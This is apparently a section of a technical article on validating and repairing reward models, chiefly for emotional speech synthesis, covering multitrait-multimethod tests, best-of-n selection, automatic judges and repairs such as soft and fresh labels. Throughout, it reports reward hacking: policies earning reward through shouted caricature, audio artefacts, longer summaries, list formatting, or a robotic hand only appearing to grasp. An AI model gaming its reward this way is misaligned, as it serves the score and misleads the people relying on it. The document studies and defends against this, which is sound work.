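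## Testing and repairing a reward's validity

A more informative test than OpenAI's trial of its GPT-4o update starts with a statement of what the score should measure and ends with people judging outputs that the reward has selected.

### The target and new data

A developer first has to decide whether the target is portrayed, felt or perceived emotion, because each requires different evidence. Acted labels are the right criterion for portrayed emotion, which might be the target of software that coaches drama students. Listeners' ratings can validate a score for perceived emotion. A score for felt emotion also needs some record of what the speakers felt.

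The next step is to test the score on speakers, corpora and cultures that were absent from the training data. Tsai and colleagues did this for EMO-SIM, the similarity score based on emotion recognisers, using corpora in English, Chinese and Russian. In four of the corpora, listeners had rated how pleasant and how energetic each clip sounded. If EMO-SIM measures emotion, its score for two clips should fall as the difference between their ratings grows. For the emotion2vec models, the correlation between the score and this difference was only −0.01 to −0.20 across the four corpora, so one unusual set of recordings is unlikely to explain the failure.

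### Several traits and several methods

Campbell and Fiske's multitrait-multimethod matrix puts convergent and discriminant evidence in one table. Researchers measure several traits, each by several methods, and correlate all the results. Suppose a recogniser and a panel of listeners both score 500 recordings for anger and for joy. The recogniser has to score each emotion separately, because probabilities that must add up to 1 would push the correlation between anger and joy down. The results might look like this (the numbers are invented):

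| | Recogniser, anger | Recogniser, joy | Listeners, anger | Listeners, joy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recogniser, anger | (.90) | | | |
| Recogniser, joy | .65 | (.88) | | |
| Listeners, anger | .55 | .30 | (.85) | |
| Listeners, joy | .25 | .50 | −.10 | (.83) |

The numbers in parentheses are reliabilities, such as the correlation between two halves of the panel or between the recogniser's scores for two takes of the same line.

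*Occupational Safety within Non-Routine Manufacturing Processes* (2025), which applies the matrix to ergonomic assessments, lists Campbell and Fiske's rules for reading it. Reliabilities should be the highest numbers in the table, and they are in this one. The two methods should clearly agree on each trait, and their correlations of .55 for anger and .50 for joy are respectable. Both correlations should exceed those between different traits measured by different methods (.25 and .30), and they do.

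The recogniser fails the last rule, that agreement between methods on a trait should exceed the correlation between different traits measured by the same method. Its anger and joy scores correlate at .65, more than either correlates with listeners' ratings of the same emotion. Listeners' own ratings of anger and joy are almost uncorrelated, so the recogniser probably responds to something that angry and joyful voices share, such as loudness. A policy trained on the anger score could therefore earn part of its reward by producing loud, joyful speech.

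Speakers' own reports would add a third method and help to separate felt from perceived anger.

Correlation matrices from real data can be hard to interpret. *EviDial* (2026) reports one for judgements of whether each of nine depression symptoms could be assessed under each of five protocols. The average correlation was .74 for the same symptom under different protocols and .31 for different symptoms under the same protocol. Subtracting each participant's average changed these figures to .62 and −.07, so most of the apparent overlap between symptoms came from general differences between participants. Before this subtraction, the figures were .84 and .51 for Chinese-language data and .55 and .05 for English-language data. The two datasets also differed in sources, instruments and samples, so the gap may not be cultural, and the study makes no claim about measurement invariance.

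*Beyond Fixed Psychological Personas* (2026) used two automatic tools to score the same psychological traits in text. The tools' scores for the same trait correlated .06 on average, and correlations between different traits were similarly low. Low correlations between different traits are little evidence that the tools distinguish those traits unless the tools also agree on each trait, because two sets of random numbers would produce similar correlations. The paper nevertheless presents them as a sign that neither tool confuses distinct traits.

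Even a good matrix can't show which construct the scores measure. *Evaluating Evaluation Metrics* (2023), which recommends the matrix for automatic measures of text quality, notes that it only indicates whether the scores reflect any underlying constructs, and how many. For example, a recogniser and a panel could agree perfectly on "anger" because both respond to a theatrical growl.

### Best-of-n selection

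None of these tests covers optimised outputs. Best-of-n selection can produce them without any training. The developer generates n versions of a line and selects the one the reward model scores highest. People who did not label the training data then rate it without knowing n. The developer repeats this with larger n and plots the average reward and average human rating against n.

Take the invented anger classifier from earlier, which gives a voice of intensity x a score of 3x − 4.5. Suppose the speech system's voices have an average intensity of 1 and a standard deviation of 1. If the intensities are normally distributed, the second and third columns below follow from these numbers. The ratings, from 1 to 5 for how convincing the anger sounds, are invented:

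| n | Average intensity of the selected voice | Average reward | Average human rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | −1.5 | 2.6 |
| 4 | 2.03 | 1.6 | 3.4 |
| 16 | 2.77 | 3.8 | 3.9 |
| 64 | 3.34 | 5.5 | 3.8 |
| 256 | 3.83 | 7.0 | 3.3 |
| 1,024 | 4.25 | 8.2 | 2.7 |

The reward rises in every row, but the ratings peak at n = 16 and then fall almost to where they started. Listening to the selected clips would suggest why the ratings fall. If the clips are shouted, the reward gives high scores to caricature, and if they contain clicks, it gives high scores to an artefact. The ratings may not fall even if the reward measures the wrong construct, since listeners may like well-acted anger.

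Detecting the start of the decline requires many ratings. If individual ratings have a standard deviation of 1, it takes about 800 ratings at each n to distinguish 3.9 from 3.8 with reasonable confidence, but only about 22 to distinguish 3.9 from 3.3. It therefore makes sense to include some very large values of n.

*Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020) describes an early test of this kind, in which people judged summaries selected by several measures. Selecting summaries by ROUGE, which counts words shared with a reference summary, made quality peak sooner and at a much lower level than selecting them by reward models trained on human preferences. The study also shows why a measure needs retesting on optimised outputs. ROUGE agreed with people on about 57 percent of comparisons between summaries from an ordinary model, but on only about 50 percent, no better than guessing, for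 a model trained with human feedback. The learned reward model agreed with people on 62 percent of those same comparisons. But when the researchers trained policies heavily against an earlier version of it, its scores eventually became negatively correlated with human preferences.

Later studies found similar curves. In *Regularized Best-of-N Sampling with Minimum Bayes Risk Objective for Language Model Alignment* (2024), quality rose and then fell as n grew for reward models whose rank correlations with the reference model were only 0.19 to 0.36. *Confidence-aware Reward Optimization for Fine-tuning Text-to-Image Models* (2024) compared images selected from 16, 64 and 256 candidates. With one poorly aligned reward, the images got worse as n grew, and selecting with some other rewards gave pictures with the object only partly visible.

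A reward that passes this test may still fail in training, because best-of-n stays close to the starting system. Its KL divergence is at most

$$\log n - \frac{n-1}{n}$$

which is 1.8 for n = 16 and only 10 for n = 60,000. Reinforcement learning can go past 200. Gao, Schulman and Hilton found that the two methods look more alike when plotted against the reward instead of the divergence. A developer could therefore note the reward at which ratings peaked (3.8 in the example) and collect new ratings when the policy reaches it in training. This is only a rough guide, since in their experiments reinforcement learning reached a higher peak in true quality.

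Best-of-n uses only the reward model's ranking of outputs, but reinforcement learning also depends on how far apart the scores are. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* proves that a reward model that ranks every output correctly is always optimal for best-of-n, yet can do worse in reinforcement learning than a less accurate one. The final check must therefore be human ratings of the trained policy's outputs.

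### Automatic judges

Human ratings are slow and expensive to collect, so developers often use an automatic judge instead, but the judge may share the reward's flaws. In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) used two automatic judges to assess optimised summarisers and chatbots. One was trained on the same preference data as the rewards, and the other was not. The second judge detected more reward hacking, so a developer who used only the first would have underestimated it.

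Yang, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *EmoVoice*, compared three automatic measures of emotional speech with human ratings. They had 25 people rate clips from six speech systems and chose 100 clips with average ratings spread evenly from 1 to 5. The table gives each measure's rank correlation with the human ratings:

| Measure | Individual clips | Whole systems |
|---|---|---|
| EMO-SIM with emotion2vec | 0.40 | 0.94 |
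| GPT-4o-audio | 0.26 | 0.77 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.20 | 0.94 |

The high correlations for whole systems are weaker evidence than they appear. With only six systems, swapping two neighbours in an otherwise perfect ranking still gives a correlation of 0.94. The systems' average human ratings also ranged widely, from 1.4 to 4.4. Correlations for individual clips matter more for a reward, because best-of-n and reinforcement learning compare versions of the same sentence. All three of these were below 0.5, though the two language models are now old.

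Tsai, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Human-Aligned Judgement of Speech Emotion Similarity*, trained a measure directly on human comparisons. For their data set, SES-Bench, five people heard a reference recording and two synthetic clips, and rated which clip was closer to the reference in emotion on a seven-point scale from "clearly closer" for one clip, through "same", to "clearly closer" for the other. The target is therefore explicitly perceived emotion. The 2,974 training comparisons used podcast recordings as references. The 848 test comparisons used acted recordings from CREMA-D, and each included a clip from a speech system absent from training.

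The resulting model, SES-Judge, computes an embedding for each recording and uses cosine similarity as its score. On the 635 test comparisons where most people preferred one clip, its scores matched the majority's choice 75.0 percent of the time, compared with 65.5 percent for ordinary EMO-SIM and 60.6 percent for Gemini 3.8 Flash. Its rank correlation with average human ratings was 0.53, compared with 0.31 for EMO-SIM.

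Much of this improvement may not require comparisons. A similarity measure with the same audio encoder, trained on listeners' ratings of how pleasant, energetic and dominant podcast speech sounded, reached 71.7 percent. SES-Judge's advantage over this measure is statistically significant but small, and it chose the wrong clip in a quarter of fairly clear cases. Nobody has yet reported using SES-Judge as a reward, though its developers plan to. A best-of-n test would be a sensible first step.

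Benchmarks for chatbot reward models can also give credit for irrelevant cues. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) describes two such artefacts in RewardBench, once the most popular of these benchmarks. In its mathematics questions, the correct solutions put the final answer in a box and the incorrect ones put it after the heading "# Answer", so a reward model could choose correctly without checking the mathematics. In some of the hard chat questions, GPT-4 decided which reply was better, which favours reward models trained on GPT-4's judgements. A simple check for the first artefact is to give the correct and incorrect answers the same format and see whether accuracy falls.

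### What each repair addresses

The common repairs address different failures. A KL penalty can limit how far any of the three goes, but it doesn't correct the score.

| Repair | Caricature | Artefact | Wrong construct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spontaneous recordings | Reduces it | Little effect | Helps if the labels fit the target |
| Labels that keep disagreement | Little effect | Little effect | Helps with mixed emotions |
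| Fresh labels on the policy's outputs | Reduces it | Reduces it | Helps if the target is perceived emotion |
| Ensembles of similar models | Little effect | Reduces it | No effect |
| Several different rewards | Depends on the rewards | Depends on the rewards | Helps only if one measures the target |

In the invented example, training on recordings of spontaneous anger reduced the incentive to exaggerate. It would do little about artefacts, and its benefit for a real reward is still unknown.

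Changing the source of the labels may matter as much as changing the recordings. The SES-Judge study also trained emotion classifiers with and without synthetic clips that had inherited the reference recording's emotion label. Like an acted label, an inherited label records what a clip was supposed to express. Adding these clips made similarity measures based on the classifiers less accurate in all six comparisons, by 0.3 to 5.4 points, probably because many of the clips did not convey the emotion they were labeled with.

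**Labels that keep disagreement.** If three of five listeners hear anger in a clip and two hear no emotion, a majority label pushes the recogniser's probability of anger towards 1. A soft label keeps the proportions, and the loss becomes

$$-0.6 \log p - 0.4 \log (1-p)$$

The loss is lowest, at 0.67, when p is 0.6, and rises to 1.85 when p is 0.99. Training therefore moves the recogniser's prediction towards 0.6, which reflects the clip's ambiguity, so researchers don't need to discard the clip.

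HelpSteer3-Preference takes the opposite approach. Wang, Zeng and colleagues kept the three most similar of up to five judgements, and dropped a comparison if those three still differed by more than two points on a scale from −3 to 3. They reasoned that a large disagreement suggests a very subjective task or careless judges. The remaining judgements agreed very closely, with a weighted kappa of 0.89, but the filter must have produced some of that agreement. Asking the same people to judge each comparison twice would help to distinguish subjectivity from carelessness.

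SES-Judge's developers trained it on all five answers to every comparison but did not train a version on majority answers, so the benefit of using all five is unknown. Soft labels also do little to prevent caricature. Listeners agree most on intense expressions, so a soft-label score still rewards a policy for producing them. The label smoothing that Wang and colleagues used in RRPO is a better remedy.

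One repair is to collect **fresh labels on the policy's outputs**. People who hear a click or a ridiculous shout can mark it down, and the next reward model can learn from their labels. In *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) tested this approach on small chatbots, using a large reward model in place of human labellers. In each of four rounds, they collected preferences on the latest policy's answers, trained a new reward model and then trained the policy again.

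After one round, strong optimisation made true quality collapse below the starting model's once the KL divergence passed about 200, but after four rounds true quality stayed above that level. The best method was to train the reward model on the data from all rounds and restart the policy from the original model each time, because policies that had learned to exploit a reward often failed to recover. Most of the improvement came in the first three rounds, and a little overoptimisation always remained.

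The experiment used the same simulated labeller to provide labels and to define quality, so it could not test whether the reward measured the wrong construct. For synthetic speech, new labels would at least describe the emotion listeners perceive.

If the five classifiers in an ensemble each give an artefact an independent random weight, as in the earlier example, averaging their scores cuts the typical size of that weight by more than half. But all five learned from the same clips that more intensity means more anger, so averaging doesn't stop the reward from favouring caricature or measuring the wrong construct.

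Eisenstein and colleagues found a similar pattern with real preference data. In one test of best-of-n summaries, an automatic judge rated the selected summary above an ordinary one 85.3 percent of the time with a single reward model, 87.3 percent with five models that shared their pretraining, and 90 percent with five pretrained separately. Ensembles of separately pretrained models therefore seem worth the expense, if the developer can afford them.

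However, five forms of reward hacking persisted in the ensembles because every member gave them high scores. For example, about half of a chatbot's answers became lists, compared with 8 percent in the preference data, and summaries doubled in length. The models made the same error when extrapolating beyond their data, so their agreement was not evidence that their scores were correct.

Combining rewards that measure different things can help where an ensemble can't. A reward for intelligibility penalises garbled words, as in HPRO, and a good reward for naturalness could penalise both clicks and shouting. But if the developer just adds the scores, a large gain in the emotion score can offset a loss in naturalness. Requiring a minimum naturalness score avoids this, although a policy may learn to exploit that score too.

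Different rewards can also share biases. *Follow-Your-Preference* (2025) combined several reward models to choose training examples for an image-editing system. The combination came first or second in three of GPT-4's four evaluations. The researchers suggest that combining the models diluted each one's biases, but they suspect that many of the models share some. The base model may be one source of shared bias. *RewardBench 2* (2025) reports that chatbot reward models slightly favour text from the language model they were built on, or from its relatives. A developer who combines rewards should therefore prefer ones with different base models as well as different labels.

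### What listeners' approval can support

Best-of-n ratings, fresh labels and SES-Judge all depend on people who judge clips from outside, and who also respond to prototypes. In Krumhuber and colleagues' work, viewers recognised posed expressions much more easily than spontaneous ones, although they found the posed ones less natural. A policy that produces textbook anger may therefore get higher ratings than one that sounds like genuinely angry people. Asking listeners how natural a voice sounds, as well as which emotion they hear, should catch some of this exaggeration, although both answers are still about perceived emotion.

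Approval can diverge from what people want. Gao, Schulman and Hilton give the example of a robotic hand that was trained on human feedback and learned only to look as if it was grasping a ball. Listeners' approval is enough for a speech synthesiser that only has to sound angry, but not for a system that detects distress in callers.

Validating a score for felt emotion requires asking the people who felt it. For a reward like Meta's, which predicts users' reactions to a chatbot, a developer could randomly assign users to replies selected from few or many candidates, then ask them privately how they felt. Self-reports have their own biases, but they are about the user's feelings rather than an observer's impression of them.
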